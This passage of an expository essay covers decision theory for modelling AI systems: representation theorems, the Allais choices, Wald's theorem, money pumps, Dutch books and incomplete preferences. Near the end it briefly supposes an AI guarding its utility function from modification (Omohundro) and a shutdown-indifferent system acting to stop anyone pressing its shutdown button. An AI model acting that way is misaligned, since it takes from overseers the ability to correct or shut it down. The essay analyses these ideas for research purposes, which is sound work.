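A representation theorem also doesn't show that the robot computes expected utilities, because other rules can fit the same preferences. For example, a robot could assign the value e^u to each outcome with utility u, raise that value to the power of the outcome's probability, multiply the results for each lottery, and pick the lottery with the highest product. This rule never calculates an expected utility, but it leads to the same choices as maximizing expected utility, so we can't tell from the robot's choices which of the two rules it uses.

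### The Allais choices

The standard violation of independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who introduced it in 1953. Steele and Stefánsson give a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

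Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 guarantees $2,400. They also prefer L3 to L4 because they will probably win nothing either way, so they choose the larger prize.

No utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences. Since we can choose the zero point, let $0 have a utility of 0. Preferring L2 to L1 then means:

u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400)

Subtracting 0.66 × u($2,400) from both sides gives:

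0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500)

Preferring L3 to L4 means exactly the opposite:

0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400)

The two pairs differ only in what tickets 35–100 pay, and both lotteries in a pair pay the same on those tickets. On the other 34 tickets, both pairs offer the same choice: $2,400 for certain or a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. A modeller who measured someone's utilities from the first pair would therefore predict L4 in the second and be wrong about many people.

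One response is to describe the outcomes differently. Winning nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a guaranteed $2,400, so we could treat it as a separate outcome, "$0 with regret". Suppose $2,500 has a utility of 1, $2,400 has 0.96, ordinary $0 has 0 and $0 with regret has −0.5. L2 then has a higher expected utility than L1 (0.96 versus 0.9586), and L3 has a higher expected utility than L4 (0.33 versus 0.3264), so both preferences are consistent with maximizing expected utility.

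If outcomes could be redescribed without limit, the model would fit any behaviour, as with utility functions over complete histories, so the new description needs to be tested on a new choice. Its numbers predict, for example, that the same person will choose a 99% chance of $2,500, which scores 0.985, over a guaranteed $2,400.

A modeller can check whether an AI system satisfies independence with one extra measurement. Suppose a delivery robot's utility is 0 for losing a parcel, 0.7 for delivering it late and 1 for delivering it on time. The robot should then be indifferent between a 50% chance of late delivery and a 35% chance of on-time delivery, where the parcel is otherwise lost. If it isn't, utilities measured using guaranteed outcomes are a poor guide to its choices between gambles.

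### Savage's theorem

Most agents have to judge the odds for themselves. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed a similar result in 1926.

Savage distinguishes outcomes from states of the world, which the agent can't control. An act leads to some outcome in each state. If an agent would rather win a prize if it rains than the same prize if a coin lands heads, it considers rain more likely than heads.

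We can use a raffle to turn such comparisons into numerical probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot is indifferent between getting a prize if the lift is broken and getting the same prize if the winning raffle ticket is one of 30 specified tickets out of 100. Its probability that the lift is broken is then 30%.

Savage's axioms include completeness, transitivity and a version of independence called the sure-thing principle. This principle requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any state in which they have the same outcome, so the Allais choices violate it too. Another axiom requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. If an agent obeys all the axioms, its preferences determine a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is again unique except for its zero point and unit.

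The result also requires each outcome to be equally valuable in every state, and a modeller who overlooks this can infer the wrong beliefs. Suppose an umbrella is worth twice as much to an agent if it rains. An agent that puts the chance of rain at one in three will be indifferent between winning the umbrella if it rains and winning it if it stays dry. A modeller who assumed that the umbrella is always worth the same would conclude that the agent puts the chance of rain at one in two.

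The remedy is to describe outcomes in more detail, such as "has an umbrella in the rain". But Savage also assumes that the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that leaves it with an umbrella in the rain when the weather is dry. More detailed outcomes create more of these impossible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that brings total bliss to everyone in every state, including states in which a meteor has wiped out humanity.

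The sure-thing principle also makes sense only if the agent's acts don't change how likely each state is. In Steele and Stefánsson's example of a smoker deciding whether to quit, the smoker's lifespan is a natural but bad choice of state, because quitting affects it. Similarly, "the engineers shut the system down" is a bad choice of state for an AI system whose behaviour affects whether they do.

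### What Jeffrey and Bolker change

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided these problems by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false. Each proposition has both a probability and a desirability, which is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true:

Des(p) = sum over ways pᵢ of Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p)

Since the probabilities depend on p, an act can affect how likely other things are. The agent also needs preferences only over propositions it considers possible.

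The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this approach. His theorem keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaces independence with a weaker axiom called averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, the agent must rank "one or the other" no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. For example, "the parcel is late or lost" can't be worse news than "the parcel is lost". Averaging doesn't rule out the Allais choices. A further axiom, impartiality, helps connect preferences with probabilities, and Jeffrey admitted that it "is there because we need it".

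The cost is that preferences no longer determine the agent's beliefs. Here are two descriptions of a robot that cares only about whether its delivery succeeds:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 25% | 62.5% |
| Desirability of success | 3 | 1.8 |
| Desirability of failure | −1 | −3 |
| Desirability of "success, or failure and a coin lands heads" | 0.6 | 0.69 |

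Both descriptions rank every proposition about the delivery and any number of coin tosses in the same order, so the robot's preferences can't show whether it expects to fail, as in the first description, or to succeed, as in the second.

The philosopher James Joyce proved that adding the agent's judgments about which things are more likely, with suitable axioms, determines a unique set of probabilities. A modeller could ask a language model for those judgments, but Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities leave out some of the information the models contain.

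Jeffrey's formula and Savage's can also predict different choices. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If we measure utility in dollars, Jeffrey's formula gives:

Closed box only: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

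Both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Savage's formula treats the contents of the box as already fixed, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. A modeller would have to choose between the formulas if, for example, someone could predict an AI system's choice by running a copy of it first.

### Wald's complete class theorem

None of these three theorems shows that violating an axiom leaves an agent worse off. Writers on AI safety have often cited them as proof that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to adopt a strategy that is worse by its own standards, but EJT points out that such strategies don't appear in the theorems. The theorems show that no utility function over money fits someone with the Allais preferences. Showing that this person will lose money takes a separate argument, such as a money pump.

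The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The lower the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome, the larger the penalty, and the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero.

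A forecaster who reports the share of heads so far will say 100% after three heads in a row, and will receive an infinite penalty if the next toss is tails. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count gives 87.5% instead. The second policy has a lower average penalty for every bias that allows both heads and tails, so it dominates the first.

Wald's theorem states that, under certain conditions, every policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility for some prior, meaning some assignment of probabilities to the states. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, illustrates the idea with numbers like these:

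| Policy | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Bet on state 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Play safe | 2 | 2 |

Neither bet dominates playing safe, because each does worse in one of the states. But an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the bets averages 5.5 in each state, and that policy dominates playing safe. No prior makes playing safe the best choice either, because under every prior at least one of the bets has an expected utility of 5.5 or more.

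Now suppose playing safe gives 7 in both states. No mixture of the bets dominates it, and it maximizes expected utility whenever the probability of state 1 is between 1/3 and 2/3.

To prove this geometrically, we plot each policy as a point, with its utility in state 1 on one axis and its utility in state 2 on the other. Mixing two policies at random can give any point on the line between them, so the region of achievable points is convex. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of this region, so we can draw a straight line that touches the region at that point without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the prior.

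As the example shows, several priors may fit, and none has to match what the agent believes. A commenter on Demski's post called the result a rationalization, since the agent may have chosen its policy in a completely different way. A modeller still needs to know the agent's actual beliefs to predict what it will do when its options change.

The prior may also give some states a probability of zero. Suppose a coin always lands the same way up, and a forecaster who doesn't know which way always puts the chance of heads at 0%. If the penalty is the square of the error, no other policy does as well if the coin always lands tails, so no policy dominates this one. But it maximizes expected utility only under a prior that gives heads a probability of zero.

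The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states or actions. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that Wald's results require strong technical assumptions about compactness and continuity. Without compactness, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), a policy can fail to maximize expected utility under any prior even though no expected-utility-maximizing policy dominates it.

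The theorem also assumes much of what someone might want it to prove. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) points out that the theorem starts by assuming the agent has a utility function. Each number in the table above already measures how good a result is for the agent, and the theorem adds only the probabilities. Demski suggests deriving those numbers from the agent's preferences within each state, and sketches how to do this without assuming continuity or independence, though the derivation would still need completeness and transitivity. The person who can't rank the egg against the album has no single set of numbers to put in the table, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

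## Money pumps and Dutch books

Philosophers use money pumps and Dutch books to show that violating an axiom exposes an agent to losses. In a money pump, someone offers the agent a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. In a Dutch book, someone offers it a set of bets, each acceptable to it, that together lose money whatever happens. A modeller could expect capable AI systems to fit the expected-utility model if those systems avoided such losses and only expected-utility maximizers could avoid them.

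### A preference cycle at one cent a step

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates a money pump with pizza. Suppose an agent starts with $1 and a slice of mushroom pizza. It prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple and mushroom to onion, and will pay one cent to swap its slice for one it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
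| 1 | Mushroom and 1 cent | Pineapple | 99 cents |
| 2 | Pineapple and 1 cent | Onion | 98 cents |
| 3 | Onion and 1 cent | Mushroom | 97 cents |

After one round, the agent has the slice it started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds, it has one cent left of its dollar. It could have kept both the slice and the dollar by refusing every offer, so Yudkowsky calls accepting them a dominated strategy. Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that an agent with cyclic preferences can start from any item in the cycle, keep moving to something it prefers and end up back where it began.

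The pump works only if the agent's preferences are strong enough that it will pay something for each swap, and if it ignores how it reached an outcome. If it prefers onion to "mushroom that I could have kept for free", it refuses the third trade and the pump fails. To limit such redescriptions, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other.

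The pump also relies on the agent treating each trade as its last. If the agent knows these three offers are coming, the result depends on how it plans.

An agent that uses naive choice considers every outcome it can still reach, picks a plan and starts on it, without asking whether it will later change its mind. With cyclic preferences no plan is best, but the agent might decide to make two trades and stop at onion. Once it has the onion slice, it can end up only with onion or mushroom. It prefers mushroom, so it makes the third trade and loses three cents in total.

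Sophisticated choice means predicting one's own later choices and planning around them. The agent reasons backwards from the third trade, where it would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting the second trade would leave it with mushroom. It prefers pineapple to mushroom, so it would refuse the second trade. Accepting the first trade therefore means paying one cent to end up with pineapple instead of mushroom, so the agent makes that trade and then stops.

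An agent that uses resolute choice picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it later prefers to do something else. It can decide to refuse every trade.

To catch the sophisticated agent, Gustafsson changes the offers. The trader now leaves as soon as the agent accepts one of these:

1. Pay one cent and keep the mushroom slice.
2. Swap it for onion, free of charge.
3. Swap it for pineapple, free of charge.

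At the third offer, the agent would choose pineapple over mushroom. At the second, it would accept onion, because it prefers onion to the pineapple it would get by refusing. At the first, it therefore pays a cent for mushroom, because it prefers that to ending up with onion. Yet it could have refused all three offers and kept its slice for nothing. The scheme requires the agent to trust its own later choices only at points it can reach without having already made a mistake. If small changes in price don't alter the agent's preferences, a longer version of the scheme costs it over a million dollars.

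A resolute agent still escapes the pump, but Gustafsson examines six accounts of resolute choice and rejects each as a defence against the money-pump argument. He argues that if the agent follows its plan against its own preferences, it acts irrationally at that moment. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, the original ones were at fault. If adopting the plan leaves it unable to do anything else, it faces a different decision from the one in the pump. And if it cares about keeping to plans for their own sake, it is giving weight to a sunk cost.

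These may be good objections to resolute choice as an ideal, but a modeller wants to know whether a system will in fact stick to its plans. Engineers can easily build one that does, such as a robot that settles its whole route at the depot and never recalculates it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related objection that the standard arguments assume a choice depends only on the options still open, which rules out looking at the final outcomes and committing to a plan. The pump against cycles therefore supports the prediction that an agent with cyclic preferences will lose money if it looks ahead and reconsiders at every step.

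Another common objection is that money pumps can also exploit agents whose preferences are good. Suppose a trader offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades, but takes it all back, plus a fee, if the agent never stops accepting. Each trade seems worth accepting. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer, because an agent that expected to do so would refuse the first one. Wherever the agent stops, though, it gives up a sure gain from one more trade. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation, not missed gains, as a sign of irrationality.

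### Betting on rain and on no rain

Dutch books exploit inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. It considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. It buys both for $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains, so it is certain to lose 20 cents.

| | Rain | No rain |
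|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket pays | $1 | $0 |
| No-rain ticket pays | $0 | $1 |
| Cost of both tickets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

If the agent gave 40% to each instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from it for a total of 80 cents and be certain to collect $1.

The argument assumes that the agent values small sums in proportion to their size, accepts any bet at a price it considers fair, and judges the second ticket as if it hadn't bought the first. If the bookmaker offers both tickets at once, an agent that adds up the prices will refuse the pair without needing foresight. But its price for one ticket then depends on what else it holds, so a modeller can no longer use the 60% figures to predict how it will bet.

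A second kind of Dutch book targets the way an agent updates its beliefs. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to tonight's forecast predicting rain, and believes that if the forecast does, the chance of rain is 80%. But the bookmaker knows that when the agent actually hears such a forecast, it will move only to 60%. The bookmaker sells it two tickets today:

- For 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the forecast doesn't predict rain, the agent gets its 80 cents back.
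- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the forecast predicts rain.

If the forecast doesn't predict rain, the agent gets a refund on the first ticket and loses 10 cents on the second. If the forecast does predict rain, the agent gains 10 cents on the second ticket but loses 20 cents on the first, which it bought for 80 cents and sells back to the bookmaker for 60. Either way, the agent loses 10 cents overall. A sophisticated agent avoids this loss by refusing the first ticket, because it foresees that it would later sell the ticket for less than it paid.

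Neither argument supports the whole of expected-utility theory. Elliott Thornley (EJT) points out that Dutch books constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. An agent with coherent probabilities can still prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion.

### A pump against Allais-type preferences

The Allais choices violate independence. Gustafsson gives a simple example of the same kind, in which an agent prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each option.

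Suppose the agent already holds the one-in-three chance of $3 million, and the gamble is resolved in two stages. The agent first rolls a die and gets nothing on a 5 or 6. On a 1 to 4, it tosses a coin for the $3 million. Before the roll, a trader offers to leave if the agent pays $1,000. If the agent refuses and the die shows 4 or less, the trader will offer to replace the coin toss with a certain $1 million.

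A sophisticated agent knows that it would accept that second offer, so refusing to pay would give it a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It pays because it prefers its present gamble, even at a cost of $1,000. It could have kept the same gamble for free by turning down both offers, so it is $1,000 poorer however the die and the coin land.

A naive agent can't be exploited this way. It refuses to pay, intending to toss the coin, and then changes its mind if the die shows 4 or less. But a different trader can exploit it. Suppose the agent starts with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which it wins if the die shows 4 or less. It pays $1,000 to replace that prize with the coin toss. If the die then shows 4 or less, it pays another $1,000 to get the certain $1 million back.

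| | Pump that starts with a chance of $3 million | Pump that starts with a chance of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses to pay, then abandons its plan | Pays twice to get back what it had |
| Sophisticated | Pays $1,000 for what it already had | Refuses to trade |
| Resolute | Pays nothing and tosses the coin | Pays once and tosses the coin |

The resolute agent gets the gamble it prefers in both cases and no one exploits it, but it is harder to model. After a roll of 4 or less, it tosses the coin, although it would take the certain $1 million if offered the same choice on its own. No utility function over amounts of money predicts both choices, so a modeller also needs to know what the agent was planning.

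Gustafsson builds a similar pump against a preference for known odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they consider black less likely than red, and the second suggests the opposite.

Continuity is harder to defend with a money-pump argument. A robot with an absolute ban on killing will pay a fixed fee to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone, and the same fee to remove a risk a billion times smaller, so a trader can collect the fee while giving up almost nothing. Gustafsson describes this as almost a money-pump argument, and concedes that the principle behind it may be less plausible than the one behind the other money-pump arguments. The robot does lower its risk of killing someone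 each time it pays, and its designers may want it to make that trade.

### Preferential gaps

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, which differ from indifference because they persist when one option is slightly improved. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and their wedding album still has no preference after we add a dollar to the egg.

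If an AI system's choices are noisy, the effect of a small improvement might not show up even if the system is indifferent between the egg and the album. A modeller can check this with a third comparison. Suppose the system nearly always chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, but when choosing between the egg and the album, it picks each about half the time, with or without the dollar. Noise can't easily explain that pattern, because the system clearly responds to the dollar in the third comparison.

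The simplest pump for gaps, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has two steps. The agent starts with the egg (A). It has no preference between A and the album (B), or between B and the egg minus a dollar (A−).

1. A trader offers B for A. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A− for B. Again, it may accept.

If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up with A−, meaning it has the egg but has lost a dollar. But its preferences don't require it to accept either trade. If it decided each one by tossing a coin, it would end up with A− a quarter of the time.

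EJT's policy for such an agent is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has traded A for B, it must refuse A−. Refusing doesn't violate its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

The policy won't force the agent to take something it likes less than another available option, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own choices. Suppose it has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, and C is worse than B. Both options are therefore worse than A, so an agent that had looked ahead wouldn't have given A up. If the agent lacks that knowledge or foresight, EJT argues, a loss may not indicate any defect in its preferences.

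### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson argues that the agent can't be at fault for accepting A− at the second step. By then A is no longer available, so the choice is only between A− and B, and A− is no worse than B. But making both trades would be irrational, and an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must be the first trade. It follows that an agent shouldn't give up A for a choice between B and a worse version of A unless B is better than A.

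An agent that follows this rule avoids the two-step pump but falls into another. It starts with the egg, and the trader leaves as soon as it accepts one of these offers:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third could leave it with the album minus $1 and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album. By the precaution rule, it therefore accepts the third. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with the egg minus $2 and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. By the same rule, it accepts the first offer and pays $1, although it could have kept its egg without paying by refusing every offer.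 Its preferences and the rule compel each step that leads to this payment.

EJT's policy blocks this pump too. An agent that has turned down the album won't later accept the album minus a dollar, and one that has refused to pay $1 won't later pay $2 for the same thing. It can safely refuse the first offer, knowing that it will end up with either the egg or the album at no cost.

The dispute is therefore about whether an agent's choice may depend on options it has already passed up. Gustafsson argues that nothing makes it irrational to take A− at the second step. EJT replies that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, namely that advanced agents won't in fact let past options influence their choices. That premise is easy to doubt, since remembering those options protects the agent and never requires it to act against a preference. EJT has the stronger argument about prediction, because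 even if accepting A− is rationally permissible, so is always refusing it, and an agent that refuses keeps its dollar.

### What the cited theorems say

Writers on AI safety have often claimed more than these pumps can show. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes the hope for a theorem that an agent must be using dominated strategies if its behaviour doesn't fit a consistent preference ordering. In his essay, Yudkowsky refers to "a large family of coherence theorems" and writes that behaviour that doesn't correspond to expected utility should somehow correspond to a dominated strategy.

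EJT checked the theorems that such writers cite and found none with this conclusion. The representation theorems aren't about dominated strategies, and Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief which obey certain axioms behave like probabilities, but it doesn't cover preferences. EJT traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness and continuity.

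A commenter called the title "There are no coherence theorems" plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and are relevant to how coherent agents behave. The commenter also doubted that the writers EJT quotes meant that every advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. EJT answered that there is no proof of even the much weaker claim that every agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer will use a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Someone could define "coherence theorem" more loosely, but the argument about AI needs this weaker claim to be true. The request for an example was reasonable, because showing that incomplete preferences are harmless doesn't show that useful systems will have them.

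### Wentworth's committees

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) had already defended incomplete preferences. It describes an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese but never trades one of those two for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, yet no one can exploit it. Wentworth models it as a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee trades only if neither member objects. Any acyclic preferences over finitely many options fit some committee of this kind. Wentworth suggests that financial markets work this way, and perhaps people too.

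The committee avoids the two-step pump because it won't swap the egg for the album. But the same caution can make it miss a gain. Suppose the trader's second offer is the egg plus a dollar in return for the album. As EJT notes, an agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers refuses the first swap, so it keeps a plain egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar.

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind. The AI researcher Nate Soares had persuaded him that committee members would make deals with one another, an argument that Soares retells in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) develops it with an example in which they share a pizza. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

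| | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree to drop those two vetoes, which would give the pair a complete ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom.

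The deal may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common, so Wentworth and Lorell use chance to balance it. Suppose that in every 100 sessions, they have 20 opportunities to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth always gives up his veto, while Lorell tosses a coin before each session to decide whether to give up his. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is that 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and Wentworth and Lorell each gain 20 points.

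Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to complete its preferences. They also list weak points: the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the deal may collapse if they disagree about which offers are likely.

The first weak point is serious. Thornley replied that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need a contract. If it knows that pepperoni will follow, it can accept the anchovy. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't realize that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest when someone else, such as a designer, looks ahead on the agent's behalf, or a training process does the equivalent, a possibility they mention themselves. Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 with *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which gives a theorem for a much simpler setting,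 where each action has one certain result and the agent's values concern only the state of the world at a final moment.

### Petersen's rule

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both paying a dollar for nothing and failing to collect a dollar. At each point, the agent rules out any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan. It then picks any remaining plan that wasn't, at any earlier point, worse than another plan available at the time.

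The two-step pump can end in A (the egg), B (the album) or A−. Because A− is worse than A, the agent rules it out at the start and still refuses it after swapping A for B. If the second offer is instead the egg plus a dollar, keeping the original egg is worse than making both trades, so the agent makes the first trade and then either keeps the album or takes the egg and the dollar.

Petersen proves that this works for naive and sophisticated agents, and notes that it is easier for resolute ones. It also works under uncertainty, although the proof for naive agents requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive. They only have to avoid cycles that contain a strict preference, even if some of the other steps are indifferences.

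Wentworth objected that such an agent, despite its incomplete preferences, may pick a plan at the start and from then on behave as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. For example, researchers might want a system to have no preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button, so that it won't spend resources to influence this. If the system picks a plan in which no one presses the button, it may then work to prevent anyone from pressing it.

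Petersen replied that a choice doesn't reveal a preference. If the agent is offered an album, an egg, or an egg plus a dollar, it might take the album today and the egg plus the dollar tomorrow. Petersen also compared the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer from that where it will go next time. Petersen conceded that the rule alone doesn't make a system safe to shut down, and that Thornley's proposal for such systems adds further requirements.

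Each is right about a different prediction. A modeller who sees which plan the agent has started can use a single utility function to predict the rest of that plan, but shouldn't use the same function to predict which plan the agent will choose next.

The rule can also close some gaps in the agent's preferences when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the agent passes up an egg plus a dollar to take the album, and then someone unexpectedly offers it just an egg for the album. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, but it must refuse because the egg alone is worse than something it turned down. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, it can still choose among at least as many options as there are groups.

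An agent with incomplete preferences can also be hard to predict when it chooses between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the first box. The first box now offers the same chances of the same prizes as the second, plus a dollar. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that rationality requires the agent to prefer the first box. On the rival view, it may take either. Even a modeller who knows every gap in the agent's preferences therefore can't predict this choice without knowing which principle the agent follows.

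### Which pumps work without completeness

EJT observes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness does. This is true of the full axioms, but Gustafsson also defends weaker requirements without assuming completeness.

| Requirement | Does the argument assume completeness? |
|---|---|
| No cycles that contain a strict preference | No |
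| No Allais-type reversals | No |
| Transitivity in full | Yes |
| Independence in full | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes |

An agent that looks ahead and chooses only by what it can still get has to avoid cyclic preferences and Allais-type reversals or risk exploitation, whether or not its preferences are complete. If it avoids them, at least one complete ranking, and usually several, will agree with all its strict preferences, but the agent need not be an expected-utility maximizer.

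A modeller can use all of those rankings together. One ranking puts the egg above the album and another puts the album above the egg, but both put the egg plus a dollar above the egg alone. If all three are on offer, the modeller can predict that the agent won't take the egg alone, but not which of the other two it will choose.

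## Whether training produces systems that fit the model

A money-pump argument, even if sound, shows only how an agent ought to choose. People violate the axioms and still function, and a machine could do the same. To predict that AI systems will come to obey the axioms, we need a further reason. The usual one is that violations lead to losses, so whatever builds or improves these systems will tend to remove the violations.

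### From a norm to a prediction

Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He starts with a system that acts in the world to achieve goals. If it can rewrite its own code, it has a reason to remove any habit that wastes resources. He concludes that it will want to be rational, will turn its goals into a utility function, and will then protect that function from modification. Yudkowsky developed the argument further. In the form that Shah criticized in 2018, a system much smarter than people would notice any incoherence that people could notice, so it would look coherent to us unless fixing the incoherence wasn't worth the effort.

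Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the steps of an argument like this:

1. If an agent violates any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI won't accept such trades, because its developers will work hard to make it competent and guaranteed losses get in the way of competence.
3. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms, so by the representation theorem it will behave as if it maximized expected utility.
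4. Knowing this will help us predict what it does.

Bales thinks the argument fails, but tries to work out what could replace each faulty step.

The claim about trades fails for continuity, because the robot that pays a fee to remove a tiny risk of killing someone gets something for its money. Bales doubts that capable systems would avoid that kind of payment. A system that promotes wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed sum for any reduction in its probability. A swindler could promise such a system an infinite benefit for £100, but the system can compare this with the good £100 might do elsewhere, given that the swindler may be lying. We could drop continuity and accept a model that rules out less, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Keeping it suits a modeller, who can test the assumption on the system in question.

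Bales also disagrees with Thornley about completeness. Bales suspects that the money pump argument against preferential gaps works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, but doesn't defend this in detail.

### What it costs to be exploitable

Human engineering, competition that weeds out weaker systems, and AI that helps build better AI could all make AI systems less exploitable. Bales accepts that these pressures tend to reduce exploitability but doubts that they eliminate it.

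Company boards are one reason for doubt. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, favouring X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X by two votes to one each time. Many boards still vote this way despite fierce competition between companies, so either such cycles do little harm in practice or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Bales also cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the expected-utility axioms than people do, perhaps because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more chances to contradict itself. Bales rightly describes these arguments as handwavey. The comparison with boards is also imperfect, because a developer can retrain an AI system far more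 easily than a company can replace majority voting.

The stronger argument is that removing a system's exploitable preferences may not be worth the effort. A money pump does harm only if someone operates it, and that person would have to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Someone could also defraud the system by lying to it, and satisfying the axioms wouldn't prevent that. The effort spent on removing exploitable preferences could instead go into something more useful, such as making the system better at finance. And if a system represents the world in fine detail, always choosing as if it maximized expected utility takes more computation than any machine can do.

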